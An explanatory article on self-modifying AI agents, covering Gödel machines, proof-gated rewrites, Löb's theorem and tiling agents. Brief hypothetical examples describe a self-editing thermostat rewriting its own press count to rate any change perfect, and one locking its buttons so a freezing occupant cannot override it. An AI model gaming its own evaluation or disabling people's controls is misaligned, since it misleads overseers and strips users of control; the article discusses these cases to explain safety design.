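# Self-modifying AI agents: whether a system can rewrite its own code and structure, and why this is hard

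## What it means for a program to modify itself

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change the parts of itself that determine how it acts and learns: its code, numerical settings, structure, or the procedure that makes such changes. The idea goes back at least to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that could design more capable successors. Early attempts edited symbolic rules or the numbers inside neural networks, while many current ones edit the ordinary software around a large language model. The appeal is partly practical, because people would have less engineering to do if a system could improve its own way of improving.

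### Programs are data

A program can easily change its own instructions. In 1945 John von Neumann and colleagues working on a computer called the EDVAC proposed keeping instructions and data in the same memory. According to the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* (2025), this let programs modify or even generate other programs. Such a machine stores each instruction as a number, so a program can do arithmetic on it. Adding one to an instruction that reads memory cell 100 makes it read cell 101, and early programmers could step through a list of numbers this way. Self-modifying code is still used. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patches its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor it is running on, and some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection.

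In these cases a programmer worked out the change beforehand, and the program only carries it out. According to Canisius' *Approaches to Relocation*, von Neumann also saw that programs might learn by rewriting themselves as they ran, but "things didn't work out quite this smoothly". The hard part is finding changes that help. Most arbitrary edits to a working program break it or do nothing, and a tiny edit can have a large effect. For example, changing "less than" to "greater than" in a thermostat's code makes it heat a room that is already hot.

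Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour (leaving aside behaviours that all programs share or none has). A self-modifying program therefore has no general test for whether a rewrite is good. It can try to prove something about a particular rewrite, or run it on a sample of tasks, which may not be representative. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) attributes the field's recent revival to a change in how systems search for candidate rewrites. Older systems had to search through low-level code or the raw numbers in a neural network, while a language model narrows the search drastically by working in natural language.

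### What a system can change

Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to the parts of itself that govern its later behaviour or learning, whether or not the change is an improvement. Ren and colleagues separate an agent's lasting configuration from its passing state, such as the intermediate plans that it discards when a task ends. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models already in use. A model may do better because its stored state has changed or because it used more computation on a hard question, and the extra computation typically makes no lasting change.

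The parts open to change are these:

1. Memory: the facts, notes and records that a program consults later.
2. Weights: the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is a program that computes its output largely by multiplying and adding such numbers.
3. The learning rule: the procedure that turns experience into changes of the weights.
4. The architecture: which operations a network contains and how they connect.
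5. The scaffold: the ordinary code around a language model (prompts, tools, control flow) that makes it an agent.
6. The procedure that proposes changes to any of these and judges them.

A thermostat can illustrate the progression from the top of this list to the bottom. When the occupant presses "cooler", the program lowers the set point by one degree, from 20 to 19, and stores the new value, a lasting change to a number in memory. Often the occupant then presses "warmer" straight away, because a full degree was too much. A second rule detects such reversals and rewrites the line of code that makes the adjustment, halving the step to half a degree. The program has now changed how it learns from button presses. But halving may be too drastic, so a third rule edits the second. Each month it tries another factor, say 0.8 instead of 0.5, and keeps whichever led to fewer presses.

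No rule changes the monthly trial or the count of presses that decides its result. If the program could also rewrite the count, it could record zero presses and rate any factor as perfect.

Designers do not have to make the six parts modifiable in the order listed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can rewrite its own editing procedure while its language model's weights stay frozen. *SIA* (2026) treats scaffold edits and weight updates as separate methods and uses both. The order itself is open to dispute. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks targets by how far a change reaches into the implementation. Tools and memory are the shallowest, followed by the code that organises the agent's work, and weights are the deepest because they shape the agent's decisions. The list above instead roughly ranks parts by how much the system's later changes depend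 on them. This order is not strict, because new weights lead to different edits when a language model writes them, and a network with enough memory can imitate one that rewrites its weights.

### How a program can contain itself

To edit itself sensibly a program needs access to its own text, and this looks circular. If a program held a full copy of itself, the copy would have to hold a copy, and so on without end. Self-printing programs, which programmers call quines, avoid the problem. *Recursion Theorem*, a set of teaching notes, has a version in English: an instruction to print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks, and after it those same words in quotation marks. Anyone who carries out the instruction reproduces the whole text. In the programming language Python the trick takes one line:

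`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The last command fills the gap with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the line above character for character. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The program stores its template once and uses it twice, as text to print and as text to quote, so it doesn't need to contain endless nested copies of itself.

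Stephen Kleene proved the general result, called the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computation that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, some program carries out that computation on its own text. A programmer can therefore write "obtain my own code" as a step in any program, and then have the program analyse, simulate or edit that code.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design whose initial software includes a complete formal description of itself. Working agents use a simpler method. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the part that makes the edits receives the location of its own code on disk and opens the files.

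A program that has its own code may still be unable to determine what that code will do, as Rice's theorem implies. It may also be unable to read some of its own state directly. Schmidhuber gives the example of the instruction pointer, the number that marks which instruction the machine is executing. The pointer changes many times while the program is reading it, so the program may have to work out the pointer's value by reasoning about its own code.

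### Full self-reference and the regress of improvers

A system is fully self-referential if it can change every part of itself, including the part that produces and judges the changes. The thermostat cannot do this, and neither can a conventional neural network. As Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, the network's weights change only through a fixed learning rule, so the researcher has decided part of the learning in advance.

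The usual argument for full self-reference is a regress. If a fixed program A improves a program B, B can become only what A is able to produce, and any blind spot in A's design persists however long the process runs. Adding a third program to improve A may remove A's blind spots, but those of the third program are then permanent. Zhang and colleagues write that another level "merely shifts the issue upward". The stack of programs either ends in an improver that nothing improves or never ends. Like Schmidhuber before them, they avoid this by making the improver part of the program it improves, so a change to the program can also change how it makes its next change.

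The argument establishes less than it seems to, because a fixed improver need not put any solution out of reach. Leonid Levin's universal search never changes its own procedure, yet on problems whose solutions are quick to check, it is slower than the best possible program by at most a constant factor. Schmidhuber puts that factor at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and a search that cannot edit itself can never reduce it. A fixed improver may therefore limit how fast a system finds solutions rather than which ones it can find, but with a factor this large the distinction has no practical value.

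Letting an improver edit itself does not guarantee progress, because it can damage itself, and every later version is then built on the damaged one. This is one reason designers keep some parts fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should be able to change how it selects and evaluates its own variants, but they kept both fixed in their main experiments, which they say helps stability and safety. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) reviewed existing self-improving agents in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* and concluded that most run inside loops that people designed and fixed.

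Sometimes the fixed part is a person. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb as editable data and could write and test new ones. But Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

Some layer beneath the software always stays fixed. A Python agent can rewrite every line of its code, but the interpreter, the program that executes the code, determines what each line does. If the agent also rewrites the interpreter, the processor determines what the new interpreter does. In Schmidhuber's design, a rewrite can change everything except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. Schmidhuber allows that a machine with a lifetime of a hundred years might use ten of them to build faster hardware, but the new hardware would also have fixed circuits. "Every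 part of itself" therefore has to mean every part of the software on a given machine.

### Why weights change smoothly and code does not

Most machine learning changes only weights, and it does so with a method that transfers badly to everything else on the list. A network with two weights is enough to show the method. The network multiplies its input x by a first weight w₁, then multiplies the result by a second weight w₂ to get its output y:

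y = w₂ × (w₁ × x)

Its architecture is two multiplications in a row. Practical networks can have billions of weights or more, with non-linear operations between the multiplications. Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, so that y = 1. If the correct answer is 2, the squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1.

The gradient is the set of rates at which the error changes as each weight changes slightly. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes these rates for all weights, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output:

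- The error changes with the output at the rate 2 × (y − 2) = −2.
- The output changes with w₂ at the rate w₁ × x = 0.5, so the error changes with w₂ at −2 × 0.5 = −1.
- The output changes with w₁ at the rate w₂ × x = 2, so the error changes with w₁ at −2 × 2 = −4.

Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and w₁ has four times the effect of w₂. Both calculations used the first result, −2. In a large network, sharing intermediate results this way lets one backward pass find the rates for every weight with little more computation than running the network. A simple learning rule then subtracts a tenth of each weight's rate from that weight. The weights become 0.9 and 2.1, the output becomes 1.89, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.012.

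The steps must be small because the rates hold only near the weights at which the algorithm computed them. Subtracting the full rates instead of a tenth of them would change the weights to 4.5 and 3, the output to 13.5 and the error to more than 132. Code and architecture can't be changed in small steps. Replacing the second multiplication with an addition at the original weights would make the output 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and reduce the error from 1 to 0.25. The gradient doesn't reveal this improvement, because it describes only slight changes to the two weights, and the program has no setting slightly different from "multiply". The same is true of the "less than" in the thermostat. Researchers have devised ways to estimate or construct a slope for such choices, though these have drawbacks. In general, a system that edits its own code or structure needs another source of proposals and another way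 to tell which ones are good.

### Four questions

Self-modifying systems differ most in what proposes changes, what judges them, and how much of the system neither can affect. Four questions make these differences clear, and the answers differ even between the two toy systems.

| Question | Two-weight network | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| What can the system change? | Its two weights | The set point, the size of the step, and the factor that shrinks the step |
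| What proposes a change? | The gradient | Button presses, reversals and the monthly trial |
| What decides whether the change stays? | Nothing: the learning rule applies every step without checking that the error fell | For the factor, the count of presses; for the set point and the step, nothing |
| What stays fixed? | The architecture, the learning rule and the measure of error | The monthly trial and the count of presses |

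## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, can rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite will leave it better off. The two-weight network, by contrast, keeps every change without checking it. The Gödel machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

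Schmidhuber requires a proof because testing a new program can take too long. The machine has a single lifetime, during which it collects rewards. Measuring how well a program does over a whole lifetime would use up that lifetime, so the machine could test only one. A proof can establish the outcome before the program runs, and checking a finished proof is quick.

### The initial software

The machine runs in discrete steps, numbered from 1 to T, the end of its lifetime. Its memory is a string of bits, s, which holds a clock, the latest input and output, and the software, p. At the start, p contains a problem solver and a proof searcher that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for changes that would improve either program.

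The designer also supplies a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from the current step t onwards:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E[… | s, Env] is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment. A thermostat that worked this way might receive a reward of −1 whenever the occupant presses a button, so it would maximise utility by minimising future presses.

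To prove anything about u, the searcher needs axioms, which are statements it can use without proof. The initial software contains these:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. For example, the instruction pointer goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms fix what each instruction costs and which inputs count as reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
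- Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on earlier outputs. They can be as loose as "the environment follows some computable probability distribution" or as strict as a complete description.
- Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of bit strings.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including, thanks to the self-printing trick, the software itself.
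- Utility axioms state the formula for u.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher tries small programs called proof techniques. A technique writes a candidate rewrite into a variable called switchprog. This candidate is a program that may overwrite any part of p when it runs. The technique also builds a proof line by line. Each line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a reading of the machine's memory at a stated time. Readings are useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it outputs. The technique has no instruction that could add an incorrect line, so the machine doesn't need to verify the whole proof afterwards.

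The proof has to end in a target theorem, which has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0, and ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". The left side is the utility at time t₁ if the bit is 1 and the machine runs switchprog. The right side is the utility if the bit is 0 and the machine keeps running its present software, which includes searching for other rewrites. The inequality means that switching at t₁ has higher utility than continuing to search.

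An instruction called check() then carries out the switch:

1. It compares the last line of the proof with the form of a target theorem. If they don't match, the search continues.
2. It works out whether enough time remains to set the bit before t₁. A proof about step 5,000,000 is useless at step 5,000,001.
3. It sets the switchbit to 1 and waits until the clock has passed t₁.
4. It hands control to switchprog.

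Proof techniques propose changes, and check() determines which ones go ahead. The machine can edit all of its software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and check() itself, except for parts that the hardware reserves. It can also replace its utility function if the present function rates the replacement higher. This condition prevents the kind of cheating available to a thermostat that can edit its own count of presses. Recording zero presses would not reduce the number that the present function measures, so no proof would support the edit.

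The proof requirement only blocks rewrites that can't be shown to score better on the function the designer wrote. Suppose the thermostat is scored on how rarely the occupant presses its buttons, and it is able to lock them. Locking them prevents every future press, so the machine could prove that this is an improvement, even if the occupant is freezing and can no longer turn up the heat.

### Why an accepted rewrite is optimal

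A machine that adopts the first improvement it can prove might seem likely to miss a better one. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem rules this out in a limited sense. If the axioms are consistent and the machine runs a switchprog after proving its target theorem, then starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is short:

1. At t₁ the machine either runs the candidate or leaves its software as it is.
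2. Leaving the software as it is means that the searcher keeps running. The utility of this option therefore already includes any rewrite that the searcher would find later, and the time it would take to find it.
3. The target theorem puts the utility of switching above the utility of this option. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it.

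Suppose that switching to program A would damage the searcher and is worth 110, while keeping the present software without any further rewrites is worth 100. If the machine waits, however, the searcher will find program B next week, which raises the value of waiting to 130. The target theorem for A then amounts to 110 > 130, which is false, so the machine waits. If A left the searcher intact, the machine could switch to A now and still find B next week. Switching might then be worth 135, and the machine should switch.

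The utility of switching also includes the effects of all later rewrites the new software would make. Schmidhuber argues that one proof therefore covers every level of improvement, including improvements to how the machine improves itself, and this is his answer to the regress of improvers.

The theorem depends heavily on the axioms. Inconsistent axioms would let the searcher prove anything, including the target theorem for a program that erases the machine. Consistent axioms can still be false, and if an axiom about the processor is wrong, the machine can correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful. The utility function also has to be a formula, which excludes any goal that nobody can formalise.

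"Optimal" here is relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and searcher. The theorem compares the chosen rewrite with what the searcher would find if it kept looking, so a much better program that would take a thousand years to find barely affects the comparison. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything.

### The cost of the first proof

Schmidhuber's searcher tries proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of generating all possible proofs in order of length. The time needed to reach a proof that way grows exponentially with its length, but a short program can write a long proof. For example, a short loop may be enough to write a proof that goes through 10,000 similar cases.

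The searcher gives each technique w a probability. If the programming language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, the probability can be

P(w) = 1/Kˡ

The search then proceeds in phases. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 1/2ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. Each technique's time limit doubles from one phase to the next, and shorter techniques get more time than longer ones. A technique that needs f steps to produce its proof succeeds once its limit reaches f, which happens when 2ⁱ reaches f/P(w). The whole search, including earlier phases, takes at most a few times f/P(w) steps.

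The factor 1/P(w) stays the same however hard the theorem is. The usual way of comparing algorithms, by how their running time grows with the difficulty of the task, ignores constant factors, and by that standard the search is optimal. But the constant can be enormous. With 50 instructions and a technique 20 instructions long,

1/P(w) = 50²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10³³

or about 10³⁴. If the technique alone would take 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10³⁷. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 300 billion years, some twenty times the age of the universe. Each extra instruction in the technique multiplies the wait by 50.

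Unlike Levin's universal search, a Gödel machine can in principle remove such a factor by rewriting its searcher, but it must find the proof for its first rewrite with the slow searcher. Schmidhuber proposes that a searcher that survives its first rewrite should spend half its time extending the technique that worked last, but this helps only after one success. He also suggests adding generally useful theorems to the axioms at the start, but leaves open which ones.

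### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast. The rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so the searcher may be able to prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of either option. In another of his examples, the initial solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings one. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

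Even the speed-up fails the strict inequality if the searcher would never find anything else useful, because doubling its speed then gains nothing. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that it proves harmless.

Other improvements are out of reach however long the machine searches. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these may be target theorems. Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for good rewrites. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, from 1967, shows that some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, so there may be no best rewrite to find for such a task.

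Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. He replies that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. The same reply applies to Blum's theorem, since its finitely many exceptions might include every input the machine ever receives. He adds that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either".

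The last reply is the weakest. Engineers often adopt changes based on trials and experience, without proof that they are useful, and many of those changes work. A Gödel machine can use trials only if its axioms allow it to turn the results into a proof about expected utility.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show more exactly what is lost by insisting on proof. They consider any automatic gate that always reaches a decision on a proposed rewrite, and they score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise. The existing program scores 0. Using the recursion theorem, they construct a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The candidate is therefore an improvement only if it is rejected. A gate that never accepts a rewrite that isn't an improvement must reject this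 candidate, and so miss a good rewrite.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only proved improvements, as the Gödel machine does, misses infinitely many improvements. One reason is that the old program may score 0 because it runs forever without producing an output. To prove that a new program is better, the gate must prove that the old one will never output 1, and no sound proof system can do this in every case where it is true.

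They also partly support Schmidhuber's reply about finite lifetimes. If each program gets a fixed number of steps and the list of candidates is finite, a gate can run them all and decide correctly, at least about what happens within those steps. But the gate takes longer to run than the behaviour it judges, so a machine cannot simulate the rest of its own lifetime this way and still have time to use the answer. A finite lifetime removes the logical barrier, but the machine still needs proofs that are much shorter than the events they predict.

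### Attempts to build one

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. In 2011, Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, described a virtual machine (a program that simulates a computer) for running the kind of self-referential code the design needs. Steunebrink explained how far the work had come in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

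His system, called Sleight, lets running code inspect and change its own source, its variables and its call stack (the record of which procedures are waiting for others to finish). Sleight splits execution into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. By default, Sleight pauses a process while another part of the program inspects it, so that the process doesn't change partway through. A program can still cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine it runs on.

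Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the proofs still posed problems. He was still working on how to describe the rules of the system inside a program that the system was running. He also didn't know how well automated theorem provers would work on running code that had limited resources and contained the prover itself. Most automated reasoning assumes that the data don't change during the reasoning. He thought that people would have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting Gödel machines as they grew, rather than simply starting one and waiting.

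### Stronger provers and missing axioms

Schmidhuber's list of common questions about the design includes the objection, now out of date, that AI systems could not prove non-trivial theorems without human help at crucial points. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with code in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs mechanically. Anthropic has formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and the company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

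The constant 1/P(w) is about 10³⁴ when all 50 instructions are treated as equally likely at every point. A language model that has learned what proofs look like can guess much better. If it gave each of the 20 correct instructions a probability of one half, the constant would fall to 2²⁰, or about a million. Schmidhuber's design allows a Gödel machine to start with such a searcher.

However, a better prover still has to be given the right theorem to prove. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The statement of Axiom's result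 depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones by hand.

A target theorem has to describe the world, whereas mathematicians can check a formal statement against a definition they already agree on. To prove that a smaller temperature step will lead to fewer button presses, the thermostat needs axioms about when the occupant feels cold, who else is in the house and how the weather might change. Loose axioms are more likely to be true but may be too weak to settle whether a particular rewrite helps. More specific axioms settle more but may be wrong, and a proof checker cannot detect such errors. If the problem solver is a large neural network, the proof must also cover the combined effect of billions of weights.

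Proofs are more practical for rewrites whose value barely depends on the environment, such as a faster version of a subroutine that provably gives the same outputs. The hard part is then reasoning about code. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on proving programs correct with language models, provably correct software is already used in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers, but researchers have studied AI-written proofs about code less than AI-written proofs in mathematics. A machine confined to such rewrites could make itself faster with good guarantees, but it could not learn a better way to behave.

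Most recent work either uses proofs for something other than justifying rewrites or drops them. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that proves theorems and rewrites its own workflow and tools. Lean checks each theorem that the agent reports as solved, so the agent can't inflate its score with false proofs. But there is no proof that an edit improves the agent, only the evidence of how many theorems the edited agent solves. The agent can't change the software that checks and scores its work.

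*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof for each rewrite with a statistical test. If the test's assumptions hold, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement stays below a limit the user sets. This guarantee is weaker than a proof and applies only to a specified measure of performance, but it needs no axioms about how the environment works. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls proof before adoption an "impractical assumption" and relies on benchmark tests instead.

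*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the original proof requirement and argues that the optimality guarantee carries over to a scheme in which language models improve themselves through introspection. The guarantee still covers only changes that come with a certified proof, so the scheme needs the same missing axioms. Even with complete axioms and a perfect prover, Löb's theorem would remain a difficulty because it limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Steunebrink raised this problem in 2013.

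## Can a program prove that its successor is sound?

If a program rewrites itself only after finding a proof, its successor will normally do the same. The program then has to prove that it can rely on its successor's proofs, which is surprisingly hard because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent "tiling" if it would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would approve others in turn, like a tile that repeats across a floor.

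Some researchers prefer proofs to tests because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If every rewrite that passes a test still has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of making 1,000 rewrites without a disaster is only about 37%. Proofs from true axioms don't add this risk at each step.

### An agent that acts only on proof

The model is simpler than the Gödel machine because the goal is either met or not met. The agent has a proof system, T, and takes an action a only after proving Safe(a), the statement that taking a meets the goal. For example, a thermostat whose goal is that the pipes never freeze may turn off the heating for an hour only after proving that they won't freeze. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it meets the goal.

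Let the successor use the same T and follow the same rule, but search for proofs twice as fast. Write □φ for "T can prove φ". The parent might argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action a only after proving Safe(a). The parent can see this in the successor's code.
2. So □Safe(a) holds for every action a that the successor takes.
3. For every action a, if □Safe(a), then Safe(a).
4. So every action that the successor takes meets the goal, and building the successor is safe.

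Line 3 causes the trouble. It states that T is sound, meaning that whatever T proves is true, at least for statements about safety.

The parent would not need line 3 if it knew the successor's actions in advance, because it could prove each of them safe. But a parent that can predict every choice has little to gain from a smarter successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to approve a successor without predicting its actions, which they call the Vingean principle.

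### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem covers any proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If such a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ itself. In symbols, with T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ":

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built with the same trick as a self-printing program. L states: "If T can prove L, then φ." T can then reason like this:

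1. L is equivalent to □L → φ, by construction.
2. If T can prove L, it can prove the equivalent statement: □L → □(□L → φ).
3. If T can prove L, it can also prove that it can: □L → □□L.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □L → □φ.
5. By assumption, □φ → φ. With line 4, this gives □L → φ.
6. Line 5 is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
7. T can therefore prove □L.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption □φ → φ means that T is consistent. A consistent T cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

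### Why the parent rejects its successor

For line 3 of the parent's argument, T has to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action available to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove Safe(a) for each of those actions, including turning off the heating for all of a freezing January. If T's axioms are true, T cannot prove that this protects the pipes, so it cannot prove line 3. The parent therefore has to reject a successor that differs from it only in speed.

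The parent can check and accept individual proofs from its successor, such as a proof that turning off the heating for an hour is safe. But the parent cannot establish that every proof it has not yet seen will be right.

Adding line 3 to the axioms would make T inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove any action safe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates what can go wrong with an example called the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at any time. The agent can press the button now or leave everything as it is until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses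 the button.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent must eventually press a button but never does, because at each step it trusts its later self to press it. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, avoids this. It cannot prove that its later self will reason correctly, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button by default. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, therefore prevents some bad decisions as well as good ones, and any way around it must avoid bringing the paradox back.

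### A finite stock of trust

A system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no system in the series has axioms stating its own soundness.

An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument. Each successor can also prove less than the one before it. For example, T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ cannot.

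Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only delays the point at which the rewrites must stop. Starting with a system that can prove every Tₙ sound also allows only finitely many rewrites, because its first successor must use some particular Tₙ, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. Adding more levels of infinity doesn't help, because every descending sequence of such levels ends after finitely many steps.

### Ways round the obstacle

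To avoid running out of systems, each one in an endless series could include the assumption that the next one is sound, so that T₀ assumes T₁ is sound, T₁ assumes T₂ is sound, and so on. In the simplest version, however, T₀ can convert any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by one. T₀ therefore indirectly assumes its own soundness, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

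To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start from a system of arithmetic weaker than ZFC and let Tₙ assert that Tₙ₊₁ is sound only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each system can check this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, so the conversion fails. The resulting systems are consistent and never drop below a fixed strength, but they prove that ZFC is inconsistent, which mathematicians generally take to be false.

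Fallenstein and Soares describe a later version in which every system proves only true statements. Tₙ proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁ only for claims that a checkable condition holds at every time, such as "the pipes never freeze". An agent can justify any number of rewrites this way. The scheme can also handle rewards, if future rewards count for less and less and a program can compute all the quantities involved. But it does not cover goals such as "the button eventually gets pressed", which no finite period of waiting can refute.

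The other method in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, called parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same system. It adds a symbol, κ, for a whole number that the system knows nothing about, and this axiom:

if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true

Suppose the successor acts only after proving that its action is safe for κ steps. If κ is above zero, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, so the parent can prove that the whole plan is safe for κ steps, as its own rule requires. The system cannot prove that κ is above zero, so it never proves the general statement that Löb's theorem rules out.

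The axiom is trivially true if κ is 0, and if it can hold for one value of κ, it can hold for the next. The system is therefore consistent with any value of κ, and its designers, reasoning outside the system, can see that what it proves about κ steps holds for any number of steps. An agent cannot run out of κ because, as *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* notes, it never learns anything about the number. But it is unclear what κ should mean to an agent in the world, or why an agent should reason in terms of an unknown number of steps.

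*AI reflection problem*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, covers two simpler proposals. Wei Dai suggested that the parent prove only that the old and new systems prove the same statements. A critic replied that acting on this result requires assuming the old system is consistent. An agent with that assumption built into its decision rule could justify copying its theorem prover, but not the decision rule itself.

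The other proposal divides the agent into an editable program that acts in the world and a fixed program that searches for better versions of the first. The fixed program can speed up the editable one without proving anything about its own soundness, but it can never improve its own search. If the editable program can affect the computer on which both run, the fixed program still has to reason about changes to itself.

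### Whether the Gödel machine is affected

The Gödel machine's target theorem compares the utility of switching to new software with the utility of carrying on, and does not include soundness. One participant in the LessWrong discussion therefore asked where the new software's consistency would enter the calculation. Another pointed out that the machine can find its proof in simple cases, such as a lever that always brings a reward, and considered Löb's theorem only one of many possible obstacles.

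A third replied that the machine calculates expected values over states of the environment, but not over mathematical statements whose truth is uncertain. If it cannot prove that its new software is consistent, it cannot instead assign a probability that the software is consistent and continue calculating.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines "run afoul of the Löbian obstacle". If the new software will also rewrite itself based on proofs, its utility depends on whether those proofs lead to good rewrites. Keeping the old software raises a similar problem. If the old proof system were inconsistent, it might later accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares argue that it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than keeping the old software.

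That last claim is too broad. If pressing the lever now earns the maximum reward and waiting loses some of it, no later rewrite can make up the loss. The machine can prove this without establishing whether its proof system is sound.

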